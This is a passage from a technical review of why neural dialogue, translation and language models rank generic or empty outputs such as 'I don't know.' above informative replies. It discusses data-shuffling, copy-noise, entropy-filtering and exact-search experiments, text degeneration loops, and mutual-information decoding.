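Regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training data, helps explain the difference. Dropout and early stopping both make a model rely less on individual training pairs and more on patterns that hold for new prompts, so they can lower the RUQ score on training prompts even when they improve the model. The best settings in Khayrallah and Sedoc's search had no ordinary dropout, and the training score rose sharply.

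A low score on training prompts is thus weaker evidence of a fault than Khayrallah and Sedoc suggest. It shows that the model has not memorised its data, and developers usually want to avoid memorisation. It does not show that the model has learned how people generally reply, and the default model may have neither memorised its data nor learned this.

Memorisation doesn't help on new prompts, except where test pairs are copies of training pairs. But nobody knows how often a perfect model would prefer the reference reply to "I don't know." on new prompts. Suppose people say "I don't know." 0.45% of the time and otherwise choose among equally likely ten-token replies. If there are 1,000 such replies, each has a log-probability of −0.69 per token, and the reference beats "I don't know." on nearly every prompt. If there are 100,000, each has −1.15 per token, and the reference never does. A perfect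 model could therefore prefer the reference on anywhere from 0% to almost 100% of prompts, depending on how open the prompts are.

This makes the default model's test score of 12.2% hard to interpret. The counting argument holds even when the generic reply is rare, so the fact that people seldom admit ignorance in small talk does not by itself show that a perfect model would score higher.

A low RUQ score would be much more revealing on prompts with few valid replies, such as "What color is grass?" The probability is split among few informative replies, so a model that still ranks "I don't know." above "It's green." has probably failed to use the prompt. An evaluator could collect many human replies to each test prompt, group the prompts by how much their replies differ, and calculate an RUQ score for each group. If the model preferred "I don't know." mainly on prompts whose replies differ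 widely, the number of valid replies would be the more likely explanation. Training the same model to fit the same data better might then do little to remove the preference, and developers would have to change the data or the objective.

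## Does changing the training data create or remove the preference?

If generic replies come from the mix of replies in the training data, researchers should be able to produce them by changing the data and reduce them by changing it back. Several teams tried this, mostly with translation models, where damage is easy to detect because the models normally work well. Nearly all of them measured the output rather than how the model ranked "I don't know." against a reference reply, so their evidence about the preference is indirect.

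### Shuffling translations to imitate dialogue

In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tried to make a translation model behave like a dialogue model by randomly reassigning some of the German sentences in 5.8 million English-German pairs to other English sentences. Each English sentence still had one partner, but almost any German sentence could now be that partner. They trained the same network with the same settings on each version of the data, and also on 221,000 pairs of film dialogue.

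| Training data | BLEU | Output length compared with references | Entropy of the output's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, unshuffled | 27.2 | 98.9% | 9.98 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 24.4 | 97.9% | 9.81 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 21.1 | 96.6% | 9.66 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 17.2 | 92.6% | 9.39 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 0.02 | 74.0% | 4.46 |
| Film dialogue | 1.8 | 81.3% | 7.92 |

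The entropy here measures how widely the output spreads over different words, whereas Csaky and colleagues' word entropy measures how rare the words are. Human translations had an entropy of 10.2, and human film dialogue had 8.91.

The output became shorter and less varied with each step, as Wei and colleagues predicted, but most of the change came in the last step. This is roughly the pattern expected from the counting argument. Suppose the most common German sentence makes up 0.01% of the data. With half of the pairs shuffled, a perfect model gives that sentence a probability of about 0.005% after any English sentence, while the correct translations share 50%. The common sentence becomes the mode only if there are more than 10,000 equally likely correct translations. With 75% shuffled, the number falls to about 3,300. With everything shuffled, correct translations have no advantage, so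 the common sentence is always the mode.

The small effect of partial shuffling is compatible with the one-to-many explanation but gives it little support. Each random German sentence is too rare to compete with a correct translation, and shuffling doesn't add a stock reply that would suit most prompts.

BLEU may also have fallen simply because half-shuffled data contain only half as many correct pairs. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) kept all the correct pairs and added shuffled ones. When they added as many shuffled pairs as correct ones, BLEU fell only from 27.2 to 25.3. They translated from German to English and used different data, so the comparison with Wei and colleagues' 21.1 is rough, but it suggests that the missing correct pairs caused much of the fall.

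Full shuffling had a large effect, but it removes every connection between the prompt and the reply, so a model can do no better than ignore the prompt. In conversation, a prompt narrows the reply even when many replies are possible. The shuffled model's entropy of 4.46 shows how extreme this case is. If Wei and colleagues used base-2 logarithms, a model that always gave the same 16-word sentence would have an entropy of at most 4, so theirs probably produced only a few different sentences.

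Riley and Chiang observed the same collapse when they removed the whole source sentence. Their model produced "And I said, 'Well, I'm going to show you a little bit.'" for every input. Removing only part of the source imitates dialogue better than shuffling does, because the remaining words still limit what the translation can be about. Beam search produced shorter output as they removed more, in line with Wei and colleagues' results, but greedy search produced output that was too long. Short replies therefore depend on the search method as well as the data.

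The film dialogue model's output length falls between those of the 75% and 100% shuffled models, but its training set was also far smaller, so we can't infer from this how "shuffled" real dialogue is. Wei and colleagues conclude only that having several plausible replies "could be one cause" of short, meaningless replies.

### Replacing translations with copies

Ott and colleagues added a uniform kind of error to 270,000 English-German sentence pairs from news commentary, which originally contained no copies. They replaced a random share of the German sentences with the English source. When 1% of the pairs were copies, BLEU with a beam of 20 was 3.3 points lower than for a model trained on clean data, and the drop was smaller with narrower beams. With 10% copies, BLEU fell by more than half at every beam width except greedy search.

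*Making the Most of your Model* points out that if 1% of training examples copy the source sentence, the copy becomes the single most likely output once a sentence has about 100 equally likely translations, because each translation then has a probability of just under 1%.

A copy is improbable only at its start, as Ott and colleagues' plot by token position showed. In an invented example, the first token of a copy has a probability of 0.01 and each later token has 0.99, while every token of the best translation has 0.6:

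| Tokens so far | Probability of the translation | Probability of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | 0.0060 | 0.0091 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.0083 |

The copy becomes more probable than the translation at the tenth token and ends up more than 200 times as probable, but beam search finds it only if the beam is wide enough to keep the copy's first token.

Khayrallah and Koehn compared the effects of copies and shuffled pairs in the same set-up. Adding shuffled pairs equal to 5% of the clean data lowered BLEU by 0.7 points, while adding the same proportion of copies lowered it by 9.6 points, from 27.2 to 17.6. With 20% copies, 60% of the model's outputs were identical to the source sentence.

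A shuffled translation is just as wrong as a copy, so the amount of bad data can't explain the difference in their effects. Copies, unlike shuffled translations, are low-entropy distractors. But copying is also a simple rule that a network can apply to any new sentence, which may make copies more harmful than other uniform errors.

Ott and colleagues also tested the reverse change on a noisier collection of 5.9 million pairs. They removed pairs that scored badly under a model trained on the clean news commentary, which left about 4 million. This greatly reduced the loss of quality with wide beams. Discarding copies during the search also helped, and the two methods together raised BLEU by 0.5 points. The filter removed other bad pairs as well as copies, so some of its benefit may have come from removing those.

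### Adding stock sentences

A copy changes with the source sentence, whereas "I don't know." stays the same after every prompt. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a closer equivalent. They added 21,000 wrong pairs to 160,000 correct German-English pairs, arranged the wrong pairs in different patterns, and examined the output for 21 sentences:

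| Pattern of the wrong pairs | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 21 stock translations, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 8 of 21 outputs were exact training sentences | 2 of 21 |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different translations | 16 of 21 outputs were unrelated and repetitive | 10 of 21 |
| 21,000 unrelated pairs without repeats | 7 of 21 outputs were unrelated, none an exact training sentence | 3 of 21, none an exact training sentence |

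Models trained on stock translations produced stock output, even for source sentences that were not in the training data. One model translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as a football player's remark about a victory. The test set was small, and the effect was much weaker when translating from English to German.

Pairing one source with many translations isolates the one-to-many problem, but the model produced rambling text such as "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" rather than stock sentences. A perfect model would have given each of the 1,000 translations a probability of 0.1%, and its most probable output would have been one of them. None of the real model's outputs matched a training sentence, so it had failed to learn the individual translations. Many valid replies may therefore be enough to produce poor output, but a model probably needs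 a recurring reply in its data to settle on a particular phrase.

Each stock translation made up only about 0.55% of the training pairs, close to the 0.45% of film subtitles that contain "I don't know". But the sources in the wrong pairs came from a different collection, which the 21 test sentences resembled. Each stock translation made up nearly 5% of the pairs with sources of that kind. On ordinary test sentences, BLEU fell by less than half a point. A stock reply can therefore dominate one type of input while hardly affecting a model's average score.

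*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found a similar pattern with the phrase "I don't know" itself. The researchers trained language models to answer questions, some about facts the models did not already know. When they replaced the answers to those unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" and changed nothing else, the models defaulted to "I don't know" on new unfamiliar questions. When they kept the real answers, the models made up answers instead.

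### Filtering dialogue by entropy

Csaky and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, removing pairs from dialogue data that they suspected of causing generic replies. They measured how varied the replies to a prompt *x* are by calculating their entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) × log₂ p(y | x)

The sum covers every different reply *y* that follows *x* in the data, and p(y | x) is the share of the prompt's occurrences that *y* follows. Csaky and colleagues contrast two prompts, for which these counts are invented:

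| Prompt | Replies in the data | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did you do today? | Four different replies, once each | 4 × 0.25 × 2 | 2 bits |
| What color is the sky? | "Blue." three times, "Gray." once | 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 | 0.81 bits |

The threshold for DailyDialog was 1 bit, so the filter would remove every pair with "What did you do today?" and keep those about the sky. The same formula gives the entropy of a reply if prompts and replies swap places. A reply such as "I don't know" has high entropy because it follows many different prompts. Filtering by prompt removed 5.64% of the training pairs, filtering by reply removed 6.98%, and filtering by both removed 12.2%.

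The filter can only detect variety in utterances that recur. About 87% of DailyDialog's utterances have an entropy of zero because they never occur with more than one partner. An open-ended question or an unusual way of saying "I don't know" passes the filter if it appears only once. An utterance that appears three times with three different partners has an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the filter removes it even if it is informative.

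Csaky and colleagues also tried grouping utterances with similar meanings before calculating entropy. One version did nearly as well as the simple filter, but another did worse than no filtering. Both put more than 5,000 dissimilar utterances into a single group.

### What happened to the 17 measures

Csaky and colleagues compared models on 17 automatic measures of reply length, word rarity and variety, and similarity to the prompt or the reference. They measured the models when the validation error was lowest ("early" in the table) and again after 150 passes through the data ("late").

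| Pairs removed | Words per reply, early | Words per reply, late | Distinct-2, early | Distinct-2, late | BLEU, early | BLEU, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.5 | 14.9% | 29.7% | 11.9 | 31.5 |
| High-entropy replies | 10.9 | 12.2 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 14.6 | 32.8 |
| High-entropy prompts | 9.4 | 12.3 | 13.0% | 28.6% | 11.7 | 32.6 |
| Both | 9.8 | 13.1 | 13.8% | 27.5% | 13.6 | 32.8 |

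Filtering by reply improved 16 of the 17 measures early in training. Training the unfiltered model for longer improved all 17, most of them by more than filtering did. Most measures kept improving until about 100,000 training steps, long after the validation error reached its lowest point at 10,000 to 20,000, so memorised duplicates may account for part of the gain. Filtering also made less difference late in training, when its advantage in BLEU had shrunk from 2.7 points to 1.3 and all three filtered models had less varied output than the unfiltered one.

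Early in training, removing open-ended prompts slightly lowered both BLEU and variety, while removing high-entropy replies raised both. This fits with Raunak and colleagues' finding that stock output comes from stock replies in the data. If open-ended prompts were the main cause of generic replies, as the one-to-many explanation holds, we might expect removing them to help most. But this is a weak test of that explanation, because most of DailyDialog's open-ended prompts probably occur only once and the filter would miss them.

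The improvements were smaller on film dialogue and Twitter. Csaky and colleagues did not ask people to rate any of the replies. Khayrallah and Sedoc found a smaller gain in BLEU from filtering than Csaky and colleagues did, and suggest that this may be because they used word pieces instead of a vocabulary of about 16,000 whole words.

### A test with human raters

*Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness* (Akama, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested two filters on 79 million pairs of film subtitles. The first was entropy filtering. The second, introduced in the paper, keeps pairs whose prompt and reply are clearly connected, based on shared topics and on phrases that often go together, such as "why" and "because". Each filter removed about half of the data. People then rated the resulting models' replies to 100 prompts.

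| Filter | Acceptable replies | Words per reply | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 8.4 | 6.4% |
| Entropy of the prompt | 75% | 8.0 | 9.4% |
| Entropy of the reply | 35% | 18.3 | 6.9% |
| Connection between prompt and reply | 85% | 7.1 | 27.8% |

Filtering by reply, which had worked best for Csaky and colleagues, made replies much longer and much worse. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because this experiment removed half of the data rather than 7%, but it shows that the best filter depends on the data and the threshold.

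The replies that the connection filter kept and those it removed were almost equally varied, with distinct-2 scores of 0.472 and 0.470, and had the same average length, so the filter did not work by removing generic replies. Yet the model trained on the remaining pairs produced far more varied output, most likely because the prompt was more useful for predicting the reply in those pairs. This is roughly the reverse of Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which weakening the connection between prompts and replies made the output less varied.

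### What remains after filtering

Models still gave generic replies after each of these filters was applied to their training data. When Akama and colleagues gave their models the prompt "Which is where exactly?", every model began its reply with "I don't know". The model trained without high-entropy replies gave the longest reply, "I don't know what you're talking about, but I don't know where you are." In one of Csaky and colleagues' printed examples, filtering replaced one stock phrase with another. A model trained on unfiltered data answered a remark about a high-speed chase scene with "i'm not sure", and the model trained on filtered data answered "i'm so sorry".

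The preference survives filtering too. Khayrallah and Sedoc's default model, trained on filtered data, still ranked "I don't know." above the reference on most of its training prompts. This is surprising if the filter worked as intended, because it should have removed nearly every pair in which "I don't know." was the whole reply. Khayrallah and Sedoc don't say how many remained. If few or none did, a perfect model of the filtered data would give that reply almost no probability, and the counting argument could not explain why the reply still ranked above most references.

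A better explanation is that the network builds the phrase from tokens it has learned elsewhere. The filter keeps longer replies that occur only once, such as "I don't know, but I feel terrible." The network still learns from these that "know" often follows "I don't", and it learns from many other replies to end a sentence with a period. A model that fits its data loosely will then give the whole phrase a high per-token score, even if the phrase was rarely or never a complete reply in its training data. Tuning largely removed the preference on the filtered training prompts without further filtering, which supports this explanation.

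The experiments therefore suggest that the preference has more than one cause. Adding the same reply for many prompts to the training data can make a model produce that reply, and weakening the connection between prompt and reply makes output blander. Removing stock replies helps somewhat, but a network that makes little use of the prompt still falls back on common words.

A more direct experiment would add "I don't know." to a clean dialogue data set at several rates, keep the other pairs the same, and calculate the RUQ score at each rate. Researchers have begun to run comparable tests on newer language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) identifies individual training examples that contribute to a model's tendency to decline to answer, and compares the effects of deleting them, giving them more weight, and rewriting their replies.

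## Is this the same failure as empty translations and repetitive text?

Other kinds of language model also give a high probability to poor output. Translation models often give their highest probability to an empty translation, and models that continue a passage can get stuck repeating one phrase. As with "I don't know", probability is divided among many good outputs, while the bad output takes only a few forms. But length explains much of the empty-translation problem and little of the other two, and only repetition gets worse as the text gets longer.

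### Search errors and model errors

A search error occurs when the decoder misses the highest-scoring output, as greedy search does in the toy example with "yes" and "ok". A model error occurs when the highest-scoring output is itself bad. A more thorough search reduces search errors but makes model errors more visible.

RUQ involves no search, so a search error can't explain why "I don't know." scores above the reference. Khayrallah and Sedoc therefore treat the ranking as a fault of the model, which developers should fix by correcting the data or the model.

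Preferring "I don't know" to the informative reply isn't quite a model error in the usual sense, since some third reply may score higher than both. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader definition that covers it. The paper compares a model's ranking of many candidate translations with a ranking by quality, so the model makes an error whenever it gives the worse of two translations a higher probability. RUQ applies the same test to one pair of replies per prompt.

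By the counting argument, even a perfect model of human conversation could fail this test on open-ended prompts, so a model error in this sense doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned something wrong.

### Finding the most probable translation

For years nobody knew how often translation models made each kind of error, because nobody could find the true mode. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the general point that finding the most probable complete text can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

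Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a practical method for translation. It relies on the fact that each added token lowers the total log-probability:

1. Beam search finds a complete translation with a total of, say, −9.
2. A second search builds translations token by token, following one branch as far as it can before trying the next.
3. It abandons any branch whose total falls below −9, since further tokens could only lower it.
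4. When it finds a complete translation with a better total, that total becomes the new threshold.

The search tries the end-of-sentence marker first at every step. For example, if the empty translation has a total of −8, the threshold immediately rises to −8 and the search can discard many more branches. The translation that remains at the end is certain to be the mode.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on a Transformer that translated 2,169 sentences of English news into German:

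| Search method | BLEU | Output length compared with references | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 102% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 100% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 6% | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. Beam search produced good translations only because it missed these empty ones. Even with 100 candidates, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. A larger Transformer did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

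Beam search can miss the empty translation, which consists of a single end marker, even when it is more probable than every translation the search keeps. Suppose the marker has a probability of 0.04% at the first position. At least ten ordinary words will probably score higher there, so a beam of ten drops the empty translation immediately. Each surviving translation then loses probability with every token, and all of them may end up below 0.04%.

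### How much does length explain?

Stahlberg and Byrne also tested whether length constraints would make the mode a better translation. Exact search is much slower under these constraints, so they used only the sentences for which it finished. Those sentences make up 48.3% of the test set, so the BLEU scores from these tests are not comparable with the 30.3 above.

They first required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source. Many of the most probable translations that met this requirement were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so the model favoured short translations in general, not just empty ones. When they instead required each translation to be as long as the beam search output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0. Exact search scored 37.9 when they required the length of the human translation.

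Dividing the score by the number of tokens raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that this correction fixes the length but not the underlying fault, because beam search without it scored 37.0. The 0.6-point gap is weak evidence for this, since the correction also lowered beam search to 36.3. With the correction, exact search did no worse than beam search, at least on the sentences where exact search could finish.

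Yoshida and colleagues printed the most probable translations at fixed lengths, which makes the effect easier to understand. One Chinese headline reports that bombs at tourist sites in Thailand killed four people. The last column divides each total by the number of tokens, including the end marker:

| Tokens | Most probable translation of that length | Total log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
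| 1 | (empty) | −7.91 | −7.9 |
| 4 | Four people died | −9.22 | −2.3 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | −9.77 | −1.6 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 | −1.3 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | −10.63 | −1.1 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 | −0.8 |

The empty translation has the best total score and by far the worst per-token score. RUQ uses per-token scores, and comparing the empty translation with the twelve-token one in the same way would reveal no problem. "I don't know." often scores higher than the reference even per token, so a bias toward short output can't explain the RUQ results.

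Length could still affect what a dialogue model outputs. Khayrallah and Sedoc used beam search without length correction, which gave short replies of every kind an advantage.

Yoshida and colleagues expected that removing empty output might uncover another fault, such as repetition. It did not, although they could search only for outputs of up to 12 tokens. The translations were nearly always fluent when they were allowed enough tokens. A small GPT-2 model that wrote the last sentence of five-sentence stories did equally well, and all 30 of the fixed-length endings printed in the paper were grammatical and relevant. For a story about a girl who loves the night sky and gets a telescope, the model's most probable ending was empty, but its most probable seven-token ending was "Sarah loved her new telescope.", exactly what the human author wrote. The empty ending was only about twice as probable.

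Fixing the length would probably help less in dialogue, because people can be evasive at any length. "I don't know what to do." also scored above the reference in Khayrallah and Sedoc's default models, even though it is twice as long as some informative replies.

### Exact modes of larger models

By storing less information during the search, Yoshida and colleagues extended it to LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion weights, and to two models that other researchers had made from it. Alpaca is a version trained to follow instructions, and Guanaco is a version trained for chat. The team searched for each model's most probable response to 1,000 instructions:

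| Model | Instructions with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 0.011% |
| Alpaca | 16% | 0.0018% |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 0.00025% |

The typical probabilities are geometric means. At a probability of 0.011%, an empty response would appear about once in 9,000 random samples, even though it is LLaMA's single most probable response to most instructions.

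For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a "no output" marker. This is the closest match to "I don't know" in any of these experiments, because the marker is a fixed phrase that declines to answer and would fit almost any instruction equally well.

The pattern of empty modes fits the counting argument. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer. Alpaca and Guanaco mostly had empty modes for open-ended requests. In translation, empty modes became more common as the source sentence got longer, even though the probability of an empty output fell. The probability of the best translation must have fallen even faster, as one would expect if longer sentences have many more valid translations.

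The number of valid outputs is only part of the explanation. The story model gave an empty ending a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000. Its training stories were clean, so Yoshida and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than to noise in the data. They suspect the model kept some of what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where a text ends.

Training choices also make a large difference. Yan and colleagues measured how often the mode was empty for several English-to-German models:

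| Training | Empty modes | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer with label smoothing | 64.7% | 27.2 |
| No label smoothing | 34.9% | 26.8 |
| Model-made translations added to the data | 0.9% | 28.1 |
| Encoder with 18 layers | 53.6% | 28.0 |

Label smoothing alone could make the empty translation the most probable output, because it gives an end marker at the very start a small target probability. With smoothing of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, that probability is about 0.0003%, while a 30-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of only 0.00002%.

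The model-made translations probably helped for a different reason. Machine translations tend to vary less than human ones, so adding them concentrates probability on fewer good outputs.

Removing label smoothing nearly halved the share of empty modes but slightly lowered BLEU. As with RUQ and human ratings, a better ranking did not guarantee better output. Khayrallah and Sedoc found that label smoothing helped in dialogue, but they measured this with METEOR, so it is unclear whether smoothing strengthens or weakens the preference for "I don't know".

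Some of LLaMA's and Guanaco's modes instead repeated all or part of the instruction, which fixing the length would not have prevented. Yoshida and colleagues therefore guided LLaMA's beam search with a classifier that estimated whether a partial response was likely to turn out well. Human raters preferred the guided responses for 55.0% of instructions and the ordinary ones for 30.5%. LLaMA evidently gave fairly high probabilities to some good responses that ordinary beam search did not return.

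No one seems to have published exact modes for larger models since. Researchers have instead studied how newer models repeat themselves and whether the models' more probable answers are better.

### Bland and looping text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that high-probability text can be bad even when it is long. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a continuation as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

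| Source of the text | Perplexity | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.5 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.5 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.7 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.36% |

Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, here 95%. Text from ordinary sampling rarely got stuck repeating itself but was often incoherent.

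With a beam of 32, GPT-2 continued a story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university, but with a beam of 64 or more, it stopped before writing anything. The same model can therefore repeat itself or return empty output depending on how thoroughly the decoder searches.

Holtzman and colleagues argue that loops are not search errors. Human text has a much lower probability per token than beam search output, so a better search would not make the output more human-like. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, as Grice's maxims imply, and so don't choose the most predictable words. They doubt that larger models trained with the same objective would solve the problem.

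Grice may be right that writers try to be informative, but the gap in probability doesn't depend on it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, but a long run almost never produces it, just as Yoshida and colleagues' imagined stories almost never come out free of misspellings. Human text can likewise be less probable than the mode simply because there are so many ways to write it.

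The coin example doesn't explain loops, though, because a run of heads doesn't make the next toss more likely to land heads. In GPT-2, each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly sampled ones.

The effect becomes very large over a long text. At the average perplexities in the table, 200 tokens of beam search output have a total log-probability of about −78, compared with −503 for human text. "I don't know." is only a few tokens long, which is too short for this kind of feedback to raise its probability.

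### The likelihood trap

Quality can rise with probability, up to a point. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely varying probabilities. Ratings rose with total log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap.

For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a continuation with a total log probability of −74 sensibly discussed the football team, while one with a total of −14 soon began to repeat the prompt. The method called for exactly 30 tokens per continuation, so brevity can't explain why the most probable ones were worse.

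Fewer than 0.5% of random samples were probable enough to lie beyond the turning point. The trap mainly affects decoders that search for high-probability text.

Zhang and colleagues use "I don't know" to make a different point, that a remark can be reasonable in most cases but make for poor conversation when a chatbot says it on every turn. The trap they measured concerns text that is bad on its own. Their raters judged single continuations, so a sensible "I don't know" might have received a decent rating.

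The continuations came from different prompts, so the rise in ratings may reflect easier prompts, which GPT-2 continues both more confidently and better. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) separated the effect of the question from that of the answer's probability, using correctness instead of ratings and Qwen and Olmo models with up to eight billion weights. Across different questions, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. But among 32 answers to the same question, probability had no consistent relationship with correctness on five of the six tests, and only a mathematics test showed a positive one on average.

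Correctness and informativeness are different, but RUQ also compares replies to the same prompt. If probability is a poor guide to which of a newer model's answers is correct, it may also be a poor guide to which reply is informative.

### Loops in newer models

Larger models repeat themselves less, but size alone has not solved the problem. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat earlier ones. Among Meta's OPT models, this share fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion weights but was still high at 66 billion.

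Models trained on more repetitive text also produced more repetitive text. Llama 2 had a repetition rate of 47.8%. Further training on the Alpaca instructions, which contain little repetition, lowered this to 15.1%, while training on instructions made from a more repetitive Wikipedia collection raised it to 54.1%. The two collections also differ in other ways, but the result resembles the translation experiments in which stock sentences in the data led to stock output.

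Loops have become a problem again in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on problems from an American mathematics contest. With greedy search, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-weight version in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of its responses, although the larger model whose answers it was trained on looped in only 4%. The small model must have learned something wrong, because a perfect copy would have looped no more often than the larger model.

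Their proposed explanation uses the same arithmetic as the counting argument. Suppose the right next step varies with the problem, and the model can't predict which of *n* possible steps is right. An easy alternative, such as restating a known fact, occurs with probability *p* on every problem. Likelihood training then leads the model to assign probability *p* to the easy step and (1 − *p*)/*n* to each of the others. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy step gets 30% and the right one only 14%, even though the teacher took the right step 70% of the time.

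In the counting argument, *n* is the number of valid replies, but here it is the number of replies the model can't rule out. The two differ for questions with one obvious answer, like "What color is grass?" Suppose a network has learned only that the answer is one of ten colors, and that people say "I don't know." to such questions 10% of the time. Each color gets 9%, so "I don't know." is the most likely reply. Better training could fix this by teaching the network which color goes with grass, but it could not remove the variety of valid replies to "What did you do today?"

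Once a loop begins, each repetition makes another more likely. Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to find paths through simple graphs, with one in a thousand training examples looping forever. These examples hardly changed the network's behavior at the start of a path, but after the network had gone around a loop several times, its probability of continuing the loop rose toward 100%.

Raising the temperature reduces loops, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend values between 0.6 and 1. Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap. In one of their graph experiments, the network needed 67.4 steps on average at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner needed 24.6. The network still gave the right step too little probability. Khayrallah and Sedoc argue similarly for fixing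 a dialogue model before decoding, since random sampling can hide a bad ranking without changing it.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that greedy search is still widely used instead of sampling, even though methods that always choose the most probable continuation often produce repetitive text.

### Which failures share a cause?

The table compares generic replies with the other failures, including the copied source sentences that Ott and colleagues studied:

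| Preferred output | Does length explain it? | Is it probable from the first token? | Does random sampling avoid it? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | No, it often wins per token too | Yes, though "I" also begins many informative replies | Apparently, but nobody has counted | Many valid replies, and weak use of the prompt |
| Empty output | Largely | No, the end marker is improbable but is the only token | Almost always | Many valid outputs, and too much probability on stopping at once |
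| Copy of the source sentence | No | No, but it is nearly certain after a few tokens | Mostly, since copies are rare in the data | Copies in the training data |
| Repeated phrase | No | No, it grows more probable with each repetition | Almost always | Repetition in the data, learning errors and feedback |

Empty outputs and copies share the basic mechanism of generic replies, since both are low-entropy distractors. Alpaca's "no output" marker is another, and the one most similar to "I don't know."

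These failures share a mechanism but may need different corrections. Dividing scores by length removes most of the advantage of an empty translation, and a narrow beam excludes most copies, but a dialogue model can still produce "I don't know." with both in place.

Repetitive text is less closely related to this failure than empty translations are. Loops may begin in a similar way, when an easy continuation outranks many harder ones, but they persist because each repetition makes the next more likely. Penalising only repetition within a text, as one form of unlikelihood training does, could therefore stop loops but still leave "I don't know" ranked above the reference reply, because the phrase contains no repetition.

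## Which remedies change the model's preference, and which only change its output?

A remedy that acts while the model is choosing its output can't change a RUQ score, because the score depends only on the model's probabilities. A remedy that changes the model's weights can raise the score, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

Entropy filtering, hyperparameter tuning and preference tuning, which trains a model on people's choices between replies, all change the model's weights. Only the first two have published RUQ scores. Researchers judged most of the others by the variety of the output or by human ratings, so their effect on the preference has to be inferred from how they work.

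### Two forms of maximum mutual information

Ordinary decoding looks for the reply *y* with the highest log P(y | x), where *x* is the prompt. Li and colleagues suspected that this leads to generic replies because it ignores the opposite direction, how likely the prompt is given the reply. Mutual information takes both into account:

log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ] = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

The last term is the reply's own log-probability, regardless of the prompt. Subtracting it penalises replies that are common everywhere. A weight λ controls the size of the penalty:

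log P(y | x) − λ log P(y)

The second form comes from Bayes' theorem, which gives log P(y) = log P(y | x) + log P(x) − log P(x | y). Substituting this into the first form gives:

(1 − λ) log P(y | x) + λ log P(x | y) − λ log P(x)

The final term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so we can drop it without changing the ranking. The rest rewards replies that make the prompt easier to guess.

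The two forms would rank replies identically if all the probabilities were exact. In this invented example they are. The prompt is "What is your name?", which makes up 0.1% of all prompts, and the third candidate is garbled:

| Reply | Probability after this prompt | Probability overall | Probability of the prompt, given the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | 2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| My name is Robert. | 0.5% | 0.001% | 50% |
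| My name Robert is. | 0.001% | 0.00000125% | 80% |

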